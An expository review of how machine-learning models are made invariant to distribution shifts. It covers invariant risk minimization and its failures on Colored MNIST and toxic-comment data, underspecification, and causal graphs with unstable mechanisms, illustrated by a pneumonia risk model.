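# Who decides which distribution shifts an AI system must stay invariant to

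## What invariance to a distribution shift means, and why someone has to choose

A machine-learning model finds patterns in one collection of data, and people then use it on another. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. For example, predictions that were accurate in testing can become unreliable when a hospital buys new scanners or a company starts selling its software abroad. A model is invariant to a shift if a stated property of its predictions stays the same despite the shift. Engineers can make a model invariant to some shifts but not to all, so someone has to choose which ones, whether or not the choice is written down.

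*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes the standard illustration, a thought experiment about a classifier for pictures of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low error by labeling green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

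Real systems have made much the same mistake. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The paper then measured the effect of location using pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. After training on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, a network of that period misclassified 19% of new pictures from the same ten locations and 41% of pictures from nine others, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. Because a gap remained even with most of the background removed, shortcuts such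 as associating cows with pasture were probably only part of the problem.

### Environments, mechanisms and causal graphs

An environment is one set of conditions under which people collect data, such as a hospital, a country or a year. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) notes that medical centres differ in, among other things, the batches of chemicals their laboratories use on specimens and their patients' diets and genes. A diagnostic score from Harvard can do worse on Stanford's patients than Stanford's own score, and vice versa. A system's builders usually know least about the environment that matters most. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) points out that past data identify at best a baseline, and that planners have to construct the distribution a decision will face.

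Researchers use causal graphs to state what differs between environments. A small one for the animal pictures looks like this:

shape ← animal ← region → background

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The region where a photographer works affects which animals are there and what the land behind them looks like, and the animal determines the shape in the picture. The process that produces a variable from its causes is called its mechanism, written P(variable | its causes). Two of the mechanisms here are P(animal | region) and P(shape | animal).

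Region is a common cause of animal and background. Neither affects the other, but they are correlated because the path between them through region is open, so seeing the background helps predict the animal. Within a single region, the path is blocked and the background gives no further information about the animal.

The opposite rule applies where two arrows meet at a common effect, because that path is blocked until someone selects on the effect. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Genre and quality both influence whether a film is included. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, then horror is correlated with high ratings in the dataset, whatever the pattern among films in general.

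In these terms, putting cows on beaches changes P(animal | region) but not P(shape | animal), so a classifier that relies on shape should carry over and one that relies on background should not. That conclusion depends on an assumption about which mechanism stays the same. Veitch and colleagues keep the causal relations fixed and let common causes and selection vary. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, fix the process that turns attributes such as colour and shape into an image, and let the frequencies of the attributes vary. These assumptions are sensible for many problems, but the training data cannot confirm that they will hold in a future environment.

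### The worst case over which environments?

The usual way to make the goal precise is to minimize the worst-case error:

R(f) = max over e in E of Rₑ(f)

Here f is the model, Rₑ(f) is its average error in environment e, and E is the set of environments under consideration. The formula takes E as an input and doesn't specify how to choose it. Arjovsky and colleagues start from all possible conditions, observable or hypothetical, including switching off the Sun. They then exclude changes to how the target depends, on average, on its causes, because arbitrary changes of that kind would make prediction impossible.

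A small example of theirs shows how much hangs on E. A cause X₁ produces a target Y, which in turn produces an effect X₂:

X₁ → Y → X₂

Suppose Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. Two simple ways to predict Y are to copy X₁ or to copy X₂, and each can be measured by its average squared error. Suppose E contains two environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Copying X₂ has an error of 1 in both, while copying X₁ has an error of 10 in the first and 20 in the second, so copying X₂ has the lower worst-case error. Now suppose the training data and the formula stay the same, but E gains a third environment, in which some outside influence holds X₂ at one million whatever Y is. The worst-case error of copying X₂ rises to about a trillion, while that of copying X₁ stays at 20 as long as σ² does not exceed 20.

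If the set of environments E is broad enough, every model fails in at least one of them. Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no target and errs on a share ε of the cases in some environment. In a mirror environment, with the same inputs and every true answer reversed, it errs on a share 1 − ε. One of these two numbers is at least one half, so no model has a better worst case than a coin toss over any E that contains both an environment and its mirror.

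Arjovsky and colleagues built a test that reversed only one of the two relations a model could learn. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour disagreed with the label in 10% or 20% of the training cases and in 90% of the test cases. The task remained solvable because the shape of the digit kept its relation to the label. If they had reversed that relation too, a model would have had nothing reliable to learn.

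Other papers reach the same limit. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) says the general problem is unsolvable without assumptions about the task, which must be strong enough to help but weak enough to be roughly true. According to *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), even a guarantee that tolerates some error needs structural assumptions that connect what the learner has observed to the cases on which it will be judged. Dwork and colleagues make no such assumptions, but they offer a weaker guarantee. Their learner does about as well on an unseen population as the worst of the candidate models that pass on every observed population. If the observed hospitals are uninformative about the unseen one, that worst candidate may perform very badly, which makes the guarantee useless.

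### What has to stay the same

People use "invariant" for three different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Sometimes the prediction for a case must stay the same. Veitch and colleagues call a model counterfactually invariant to an attribute if its output for a case would have been the same had the attribute been different. In their example, a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. A model that gives the same answer for every case also meets this definition, so the property is of little use unless the model is accurate.

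Arjovsky and colleagues instead want the relation between the model's output and the truth to stay constant. If 30% of patients with a certain score have the disease in one hospital, 30% of patients with that score should have it in the next. The third property is an error rate that stays constant, or at least below some ceiling, everywhere.

The last two differ in the numerical example above. For a model that copies X₁, the average value of Y equals the prediction in both of the original environments, so the relation to the truth is constant, but the error doubles from 10 to 20. A model that copies X₂ has the same error in both, but the relation changes, since the best linear prediction of Y is about 0.95 times X₂ in one environment and 0.98 times X₂ in the other. Given the same data, a hospital that insists on equal error would pick the second model, while one that insists on a stable meaning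 for each score would pick the first. Error can also change for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as a change in how common the target is, so Veitch and colleagues limit their guarantees to shifts that leave the target's frequency unchanged.

It also matters whether a shift changes a population or a single input. A population changes when some kinds of case become rarer or new kinds appear, while a single input changes when someone swaps a word in a sentence or puts a sticker on a stop sign. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) assigns a different test to each. For populations, testers measure average performance on a shifted dataset. For single inputs, they compare a model's outputs on matched versions of the same example, which can expose patterns that an average hides.

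Requirements about single inputs can also be impossible for a useful model to meet. Suppose a digit classifier must give the same answer on any two images that are less than some fixed distance apart, and suppose any realistic image can be morphed into any other through a series of realistic images. A 2 can then be morphed into a 7 in steps shorter than that distance. The answer must stay the same at every step, so the classifier labels the 7 a 2. Only a classifier that gives the same answer for every image meets the requirement. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives this argument and then a more general proof that does not need the morphing assumption. The requirement could instead let the distance vary from input to input, but Hornischer thinks this is too weak and finds a probabilistic version more promising.

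### What the training data leave open

Good training and careful testing do not settle which invariances a model has. The classic evidence is a 2020 study by D'Amour and colleagues, who call the problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate, but not β and D separately. Pairs of β and D that fit those counts equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and which pair the fitting procedure finds depends on its arbitrary starting point.

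Neural networks that perform about equally well on ordinary test images can perform differently on other kinds of images. D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease also did about equally well on the standard test images, but their performance differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The team also found differences between copies of a skin-condition model across skin types, but the evidence is weak because only one skin type showed variation that small samples could not easily explain. The team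 calls this result exploratory.

This is a different problem from the cow on the beach. Pasture really does help to identify cows in the training photographs, so using it lowers the average error on the pooled data, which ordinary training minimizes. In an underspecified problem, a model with the desired invariance may score just as well as one without it, and which one training produces is a matter of chance. The networks in the study are old, but the argument does not depend on their age. Dwork and colleagues (2026) make the general point that, among the models that pass on every observed population, the data give no basis for preferring one on an unseen population. Researchers now often call such a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses the term for the models that an organization might deploy next even if its data do not shift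 at all.

No training method is a neutral default either. Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models. Pretraining on a large image collection or adding altered copies of the training images often helped, but the best method depended on the dataset and the shift.

### Four decisions in every requirement

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a model "robust" is incomplete until someone specifies what must stay stable, what may vary, over what range, and with how much tolerance. They leave the range to the user and think a universal range makes little sense. Their scheme covers most of what an invariance requirement involves, though a question about whose errors count is worth adding.

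Someone first has to decide what may change. Suppose that colour and shape go together in the training pictures. Wiles and colleagues observe that a model that relies on colour will generalize well if its task is to name the colour and badly if its task is to name the shape, even though the pictures are the same. Whether there is any fact about which features deserve the label "spurious" is disputed. The analyst decides which shifts to consider in *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025), which concerns where to run experiments so that the results carry over to other populations. Its set of shifts "encodes which shifts the analyst regards as possible".

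The same work caps how far a population may move, and someone has to choose that cap. Setting it too low or too high hurts performance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) simulates a business that orders stock before demand rises, and varies how large a rise the business prepares for. When the assumed rise was too small, robust methods still generally did better than ordinary training, which tended to order too little. When it was too large, the standard worst-case method overcorrected, which led to high costs.

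Invariance may be required of the prediction, its relation to the truth or the error rate, and the requirement also needs a limit on how much change is acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Whose errors count depends partly on how errors are combined across environments. Minimising the maximum error protects the environment where the model does worst, while minimising the average favours the environments that supply the most data. There are also compromises between the two, and Dwork and colleagues have analysed how much training data one of them requires. If a model has to compete with candidate models that do well at every one of k observed hospitals, the number of training examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to k. If the candidates may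 fail at 1% of the hospitals, the number no longer depends on k. Dwork and colleagues intend this allowance for anomalous sources, but a hospital can also look anomalous because its patients are unusual, and then the reduction in training data comes from tolerating errors on those patients.

There are six main answers to who should make these decisions. The first is to leave them to the data and keep only the patterns that hold across several environments. The second is to have the modeller mark in a causal graph the mechanisms that are likely to change. The third is that nobody decides, and the model keeps every predictive feature. The fourth applies to language models, where the developer can write a specification of what the system should ignore. The last two give the decisions to people outside the development team, either those affected by the predictions or the professions, regulators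 and courts with authority over the field.

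## Letting differences between datasets decide: invariant risk minimization

A pattern that holds in one hospital but not in the next is unlikely to hold in every hospital after that. Invariant risk minimization therefore lets differences between datasets decide what the model should ignore. Engineers collect data from several environments and train the model to rely only on the relations between inputs and target that are the same in all of them. Nobody has to list the bad features in advance, which is useful because the shortcuts that cause trouble are often ones nobody had thought of.

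Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the standard practice of shuffling data hides which patterns hold across all its sources. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a widely used test collection, came from different writers working under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Suppose that cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. That variation is a reason not to rely on the link between cows and pasture in a third country, but someone who pools the pictures sees only that the link is strong.

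The strongest argument for this approach is causal. The mechanism that produces a target from its causes usually stays the same when something else in the system changes. A correlation that comes from a common cause or from selection depends on several mechanisms and shifts when any of them does. A relation that survives many different changes is therefore more likely to be causal. Similarly, because one equation describes both a falling apple and the orbits of the planets, physicists expect it to hold in places they have not measured.

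*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) extends the argument to language models. If the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" appears often enough in the training text, a model trained to predict that text will give it a high probability. A person would want newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers to agree before believing it, and would dismiss a claim that one large source repeats but all the others contradict. On this view, agreement across sources is better evidence of truth than frequency within one of them.

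### From invariant causal prediction to IRM

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen had already turned the idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction, in the mid-2010s. For each subset of the input variables, it fits a prediction of the target in every environment and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in all of them. Subsets that pass are candidates for the causes of the target.

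The procedure works best with a modest number of meaningful variables. Each extra variable doubles the number of subsets, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels, none of which causes anything on its own. The test can also reject a true cause. In the earlier example X₁ → Y → X₂, the noise in Y is larger in one environment than in the other, so the errors from predicting Y with its cause X₁ have different distributions, and the test rejects X₁.

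Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the search over subsets with a learned representation. The model has two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The representation is invariant if one and the same w is the best possible classifier for it in every training environment. For the usual measures of error, this means that a given feature value h must go with the same average value of the target everywhere:

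E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment

A representation that records the background fails this test, because the chance that a green picture shows a cow differs between the two countries. A representation that gives the same output for every picture can pass, so IRM looks for the lowest total error among the representations that do:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, 
such that w is the best classifier for Φ in every training environment e

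As before, Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w.

This problem is hard to solve because checking each condition requires solving another minimization. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. The network Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier shrinks to a single number w that multiplies it. If the predictions are already as good as rescaling can make them in environment e, then w = 1 is the best multiplier there, and the error has a slope of zero at that point. The training objective penalizes any other slope:

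minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary training.

In the example with X₁ and X₂, copying X₁ gives a slope of zero in both environments. The best multiple of X₂ differs between the environments, so predicting any nonzero multiple of it incurs a penalty in at least one of them. Among all weighted sums of X₁ and X₂, only copying X₁ and always predicting zero avoid the penalty in both environments. Copying X₁ has half the error of always predicting zero, so a large λ leads to copying X₁, the causal predictor, although nobody has said which variable is the cause.

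### The Colored MNIST experiment

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task described earlier. The model has to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the labels, so a model that reads every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. This makes colour a better predictor of the label than the digit's shape in both training environments, but the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test environment.

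| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost about 17 points of accuracy in the training environments and gained about 50 in the test environment. Its accuracy was fairly close to that of a model trained without colour information, although no one had specified that colour was the problem.

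In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out a weakness in this result. The original experiment chose the settings for IRM partly by performance in the test environment, and a hospital about to deploy a model has no test data of this kind. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random instead, IRM still usually had a much lower test error than ordinary training. But when they picked the best run by its training objective alone, the chosen model did worse in the test environment than one that always predicts zero.

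### Exchanging the digit and the colour

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two signals, digit and colour, so that they can work out exactly what IRM does. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each signal is a copy of Y that is sometimes wrong, and the two signals' errors are independent. The digit is wrong 25% of the time in both training environments, while the colour is wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and Y.

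When the digit signal is +1, the average value of Y is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in both environments. When the colour signal is +1, the average is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, so only the digit passes the invariance condition. IRM therefore predicts 0.5 or −0.5 according to the digit. Its loss is ½ × (0.75 × 0.5² + 0.25 × 1.5²) = 0.375 in every environment where the digit is wrong 25% of the time, however often the colour is wrong. Ordinary training uses both signals and follows the colour when they disagree. Its loss is lower than IRM's in the training environments, but it reaches 0.985 where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero.

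Suppose the two signals are exchanged, so that the colour is wrong 25% of the time in both training environments, while the digit is wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other. This could happen if one machine coloured all the images but the handwriting was neater in one environment. The calculation treats the two signals the same way, so IRM now predicts 0.5 or −0.5 according to the colour and discards the digit, although the digit is right more often in both environments. If the colour later becomes wrong 90% of the time, the loss rises to 1.025, which is even worse than that of ordinary training in the original version.

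Whoever chooses what varies between the environments therefore chooses the invariance. In Colored MNIST, the experimenters knew that colour was the shortcut and made its reliability vary. The method finds whatever stayed constant, and nothing in it identifies shape as the legitimate feature.

A defender of IRM can reasonably reply that, outside the laboratory, hospitals and countries differ without anyone arranging how. Adding an environment can only shrink the set of representations that are invariant across all of them, or leave it unchanged, so a shortcut that is invariant across two hospitals may well not be invariant across twenty. A wide range of natural environments therefore makes the result depend less on any one person's choice.

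But someone still has to decide how to divide the data into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset at random produces environments that do not differ, while splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one is looking for. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the original IRM paper, now cites the philosopher Federica Russo's point that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and calls this a central obstacle.

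Someone also has to decide how far the future may differ from the training data. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove that an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error over a set of environments if every environment in the set has a counterpart, also in the set, in which the invariant features contain all the useful information. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the counterpart could be a picture of the same dog in the same light and wind, but in front of a green screen. If the set contains only animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps, and ignoring it is a mistake. If the set includes total darkness, even the animal's appearance has no constant relation to its name. Ignoring the background is therefore right only for someone who expects studio pictures but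 not completely dark ones.

### Toxic comments and the feature nobody varied

The same thing happened with real text in an early experiment on online comments. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) wanted a toxicity classifier that would not penalize comments for mentioning a minority. About 28% of the comments about Black people in their data were labeled toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way could learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

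The team built two training environments and one test environment, which differed in how often comments with these mentions were toxic. In each environment, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned the chosen group. Of the comments that mentioned the group, 80% were toxic in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% were toxic in the test environment. The team repeated this for four groups of topics, which they labelled Black, Muslim, LGBTQ and neurodiverse.

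For comments about Black people, IRM raised test accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1%, but lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 85.3% to 80.6%. The difference in error rates between comments that mentioned the group and comments that did not, averaged over the two kinds of error, fell from 49.6 to 29.8 percentage points. Test accuracy rose less for the Muslim and LGBTQ topics and did not rise for the neurodiverse topic. All of these test accuracies were well below the roughly 80% that the team estimated for a model completely invariant to whether a comment mentions the group.

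Adragna and colleagues then asked what the model was relying on instead. They represented each comment as either the sum or the average of numerical vectors for its words. The two versions point in the same direction and so carry much the same meaning, but a sum tends to grow with the length of the comment and an average does not. IRM's accuracy in the test environment was 62.3% with sums, but with averages it fell to chance level, 50%, in both training and test. The most likely explanation is that IRM had been using the length of the comments.

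Length does not make a comment toxic, and the team expected the model to do worse on Twitter, which limits comment length. The researchers had varied the mention of identity across environments because they were worried about it, but they had not varied the relation between length and toxicity, so the model treated length as an invariant feature. The study was small and used simple models, and its evidence about length is indirect. Even so, it shows that the choice of what to vary can remove a known problem and leave an unexamined one in place.

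### Too few environments

An unstable feature can also end up in the representation when its reliability varies between environments, if there are too few environments. Suppose the two-signal example has a third signal, a coloured border around the image. The colour of the digit is wrong 10% of the time in environment A and 20% in environment B, while the border is wrong 20% of the time in A and 10% in B. Each fails the invariance condition on its own. But a representation could instead count how many of these two signals point to each label. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time in both environments, and when they disagree, the two labels are equally likely. The count therefore satisfies the condition exactly, even though it uses only unstable features.

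The count has a loss of about 0.17, less than half the digit's, so IRM would use it. If both signals are later wrong 90% of the time, a model that relies on the count alone has a loss of about 1.6. A third training environment in which both are wrong 10% of the time would have exposed the problem, since the two signals would then be right almost 99% of the time when they agree.

More features can compensate for each other in more ways, and ruling these out takes more environments. The original guarantee for IRM covers linear models. If there are d input variables and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them, the guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. For 100 variables and 50 combinations, that is more than 52. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic because two environments were enough in their experiments. They could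 not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models.

Kamath and colleagues describe a related result by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski. When the training environments barely overlap, a flexible model can in effect memorize which environment an input comes from and behave like an invariant predictor in those environments. It then scores close to the best possible on the IRMv1 objective, but far from the training data it does no better than a model trained the ordinary way.

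### When the practical version misses the invariance

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all predictions by the same factor would help, which is a weaker test than the original condition. Kamath and colleagues show that the difference can matter even in the two-signal example. Let the digit be wrong 10% of the time in both training environments, and the colour 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. The original version of IRM again uses only the digit. The version that checks only rescaling uses both signals, and it relies on the colour even more than ordinary training does. Where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, the losses are:

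- original IRM: 0.18
- ordinary training: 0.28
- IRM that checks only rescaling: 0.38

The faulty solution incurs no penalty because its errors cancel. It is too confident when the digit and the colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling all predictions down would help in the first case and hurt in the second, so no rescaling reduces the overall error in either environment. Adding more training environments does not change which solution the method picks, as long as the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. The failure was milder with real neural networks on coloured digits, where IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training instead of worse.

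Limited data cause another problem. Two samples from identical environments never match perfectly, so a strict requirement of invariance may leave the model no features to use. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues changed the digit's error rate from exactly 25% in three environments to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similarly small changes for the colour. The strict version of the rescaling test then returned the model that always predicts zero. A moderate λ avoids this, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

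Even a perfect version of IRM would help only with some shifts. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data IRM and ordinary training need. If only the mix of inputs changes and the relation between the full input and the target stays the same, both approaches end up with the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. IRM has the advantage when some inputs are effects of the target or share a hidden cause with it, because ordinary training then keeps using the unstable inputs however much data it has.

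### Useful relations that vary

IRM can also discard too much. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example with two causes of a target:

Y = X₁ + c·X₂ + noise

The number c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. A third variable, X₃, is an effect of Y. Only X₁ has a constant relation to Y across all environments, so IRM drops both X₂ and X₃. But X₂ is a real cause of Y, and anyone who knows c in the current environment would want to use X₂. Such cases are common in language, where a word can be friendly in one community and insulting in another.

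Their remedy, partial invariance, groups the training environments and requires invariance only within each group. If all environments in a group have the same c, then X₂ is invariant there and the model can keep it, while it still drops X₃. Finding the right groups is hard, because without further information the computation needed to search for them grows exponentially with the number of environments. Choraria and colleagues therefore rely on information such as dates, which allow a user to group neighbouring years. Whoever draws the groups decides which differences between communities or periods the model should reflect and which it should ignore. The method also no longer aims to protect against the worst case, because a user has to know which group a new environment belongs to.

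### What followed on text

Most of these results date from 2019 to 2023, and research since then has mainly clarified when IRM works. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They added three kinds of shortcut: features that the label causes, features that share a hidden cause with it, and features linked to it by how the data were selected. In every case they varied the strength of the shortcut's correlation with the label between two training environments and reversed the correlation in the test.

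IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it reduced accuracy on data like the training data by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the environments, and when the environments were identical, IRM was equivalent to ordinary training. The team kept a small language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, so the results may not apply to models trained in full.

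The researchers also tested IRM on the correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. They selected biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test. Average test accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRM. The correlation occurs naturally, but the researchers chose to vary it, and they had to know each person's gender to do so.

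The same team reviews an earlier study by Dranker, He and Belinkov of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. IRM brought little benefit when that study used existing genres of text as environments, but it did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) adds that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited. IRM does not need each example to be labelled for the shortcut, but in practice it has worked best for people who already suspected what the shortcut was.

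Choosing the weight λ also requires judgement. In another experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, the names of two actors were correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative. Under ordinary training, accuracy fell by 18.6 points when the name contradicted the review. With λ = 10, it fell by 14.6 points, and overall test accuracy was slightly better than with ordinary training (74.5% against 73.9%). With λ = 100, it fell by only 4.9 points, but overall accuracy dropped to 70.4%. Experiments can measure this trade-off, but someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model that relies less on actors' names.

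### Inferring environments from a single dataset

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that an algorithm cannot take over the choice of environments by finding them in one pooled dataset, unless it has further assumptions or information. The two-signal example shows why. If we pool equal amounts of data from the original pair of environments, the digit is wrong 25% of the time and the colour 15%. We get exactly the same distribution by pooling a different pair, in which the digit is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other, and the colour is wrong 15% of the time in both. IRM should keep the digit for the first pair and the colour for the second, but no algorithm given only the pooled data can determine which pair it came from.

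Methods that do without labelled environments therefore need a substitute for them. Lin and colleagues use auxiliary information about the examples to learn the environments and the invariant features together. This information could be the date of each example, for instance, but dates would reveal only features whose reliability changes over time. Grunenwald and colleagues summarize other methods, which first train an ordinary model and then give more weight to the examples it gets wrong, or assume that spurious features are easier to learn than relevant ones. Such assumptions fail when the relevant feature is easier to learn. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) looks for the minimal assumptions needed for data in the form of networks when neither environments nor auxiliary information are available, and suggests that users add further knowledge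 where they have it.

A recent alternative creates artificial environments. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, start from a single dataset and an assumption about how the target arises:

Y = g₀(X) + noise, where the noise is independent of g₀(X)

If this is true, the causal predictor g₀'s errors are the same size on average whether its prediction is high or low. Their method therefore reweights the data according to a model's predictions, for example by keeping only the cases with predictions below a threshold. Each threshold gives one synthetic environment. A model is invariant in their sense if its average squared error is the same in every environment, and the training objective penalizes differences.

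A predictor can pass this test without being causal. In the example with X₁ and X₂, if the noise follows a bell curve, the best linear prediction from the effect X₂ within a single environment also has errors of constant size. Yang and colleagues therefore need another condition to single out the causal predictor. Without it, their method offers some protection, but only against shifts that make certain predicted values more or less common. They combine the two sources of variation when several real environments are available. On data from experiments that switch genes off, the combined method had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

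The synthetic environments depend on the assumption about noise, just as ordinary IRM depends on the choice of environments. If prices are harder to predict for expensive houses, even a predictor that uses the true causes will make larger errors at the top of the market, and the penalty will push the model away from that predictor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the causal reading of their equation cannot be tested from one distribution alone, so someone who knows how the target arises has to supply it.

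## Letting the modeller decide: unstable mechanisms marked in a causal graph

People who know how their data are produced can say in advance which parts of that process are likely to change, without having to compare datasets to find out. Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, with several co-authors, have developed ways to use this knowledge. The modeller draws a causal graph, marks the mechanisms that may differ where the model will be used, and builds a model that does not depend on them.

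One of their main examples is a model for pneumonia patients. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which of these patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), one system learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that helps decide who gets a hospital bed cannot rely on this pattern, because it would deny asthma patients the care that made them low-risk.

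The team rejected the project's most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could tell what else they had learned. The networks might, for instance, have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason. The team preferred logistic regression, in which a person can find the weight on asthma and change it by hand. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, it learned the asthma rule again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, and the researchers suspect the same explanation.

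Invariant risk minimization would keep the link between asthma and survival if every hospital in the data were equally likely to send asthma patients to intensive care. A doctor can foresee that the link will break, because the model is about to change who gets admitted.

### Selection diagrams and unstable edges

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, draw a causal graph for the pneumonia model. The part that matters here is:

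asthma → intensive care → death

The first arrow stands for the hospital's admission policy, P(intensive care | asthma). It is marked as unstable, meaning that its strength or form may differ between environments. Leaving the second arrow unmarked means assuming that intensive care affects survival in the same way in every environment.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced an older notation, the selection diagram, in 2011. It adds a node, S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may vary between environments. These variables are called mutable. Marking a variable as mutable amounts to marking every arrow into it as unstable. Marking single arrows is more precise because it lets a modeller declare, for example, that doctors' response to asthma varies but their response to low blood oxygen does not. Selection diagrams are still used, and *Partial Transportability for Domain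 Generalization* (2025) adapts them to evaluate a classifier's average error in a new domain.

Once the graph has its marks, a theorem tells the modeller which predictions are safe. Let P(Y | Z) be the prediction of a target Y from a set of features Z. It is stable if it is the same in every environment that the marked graph allows. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, prove that P(Y | Z) is stable if:

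- no open path between Z and Y contains an unstable edge, and
- the mechanism that produces Y is itself stable.

In the pneumonia graph, the path from asthma to death contains an unstable edge, so a prediction based on asthma is unstable if nobody recorded which patients went to intensive care. If the hospital recorded this, the model can include intensive care as a feature, which blocks the path. A doctor could then ask for the risk of death for an asthma patient who does not receive intensive care.

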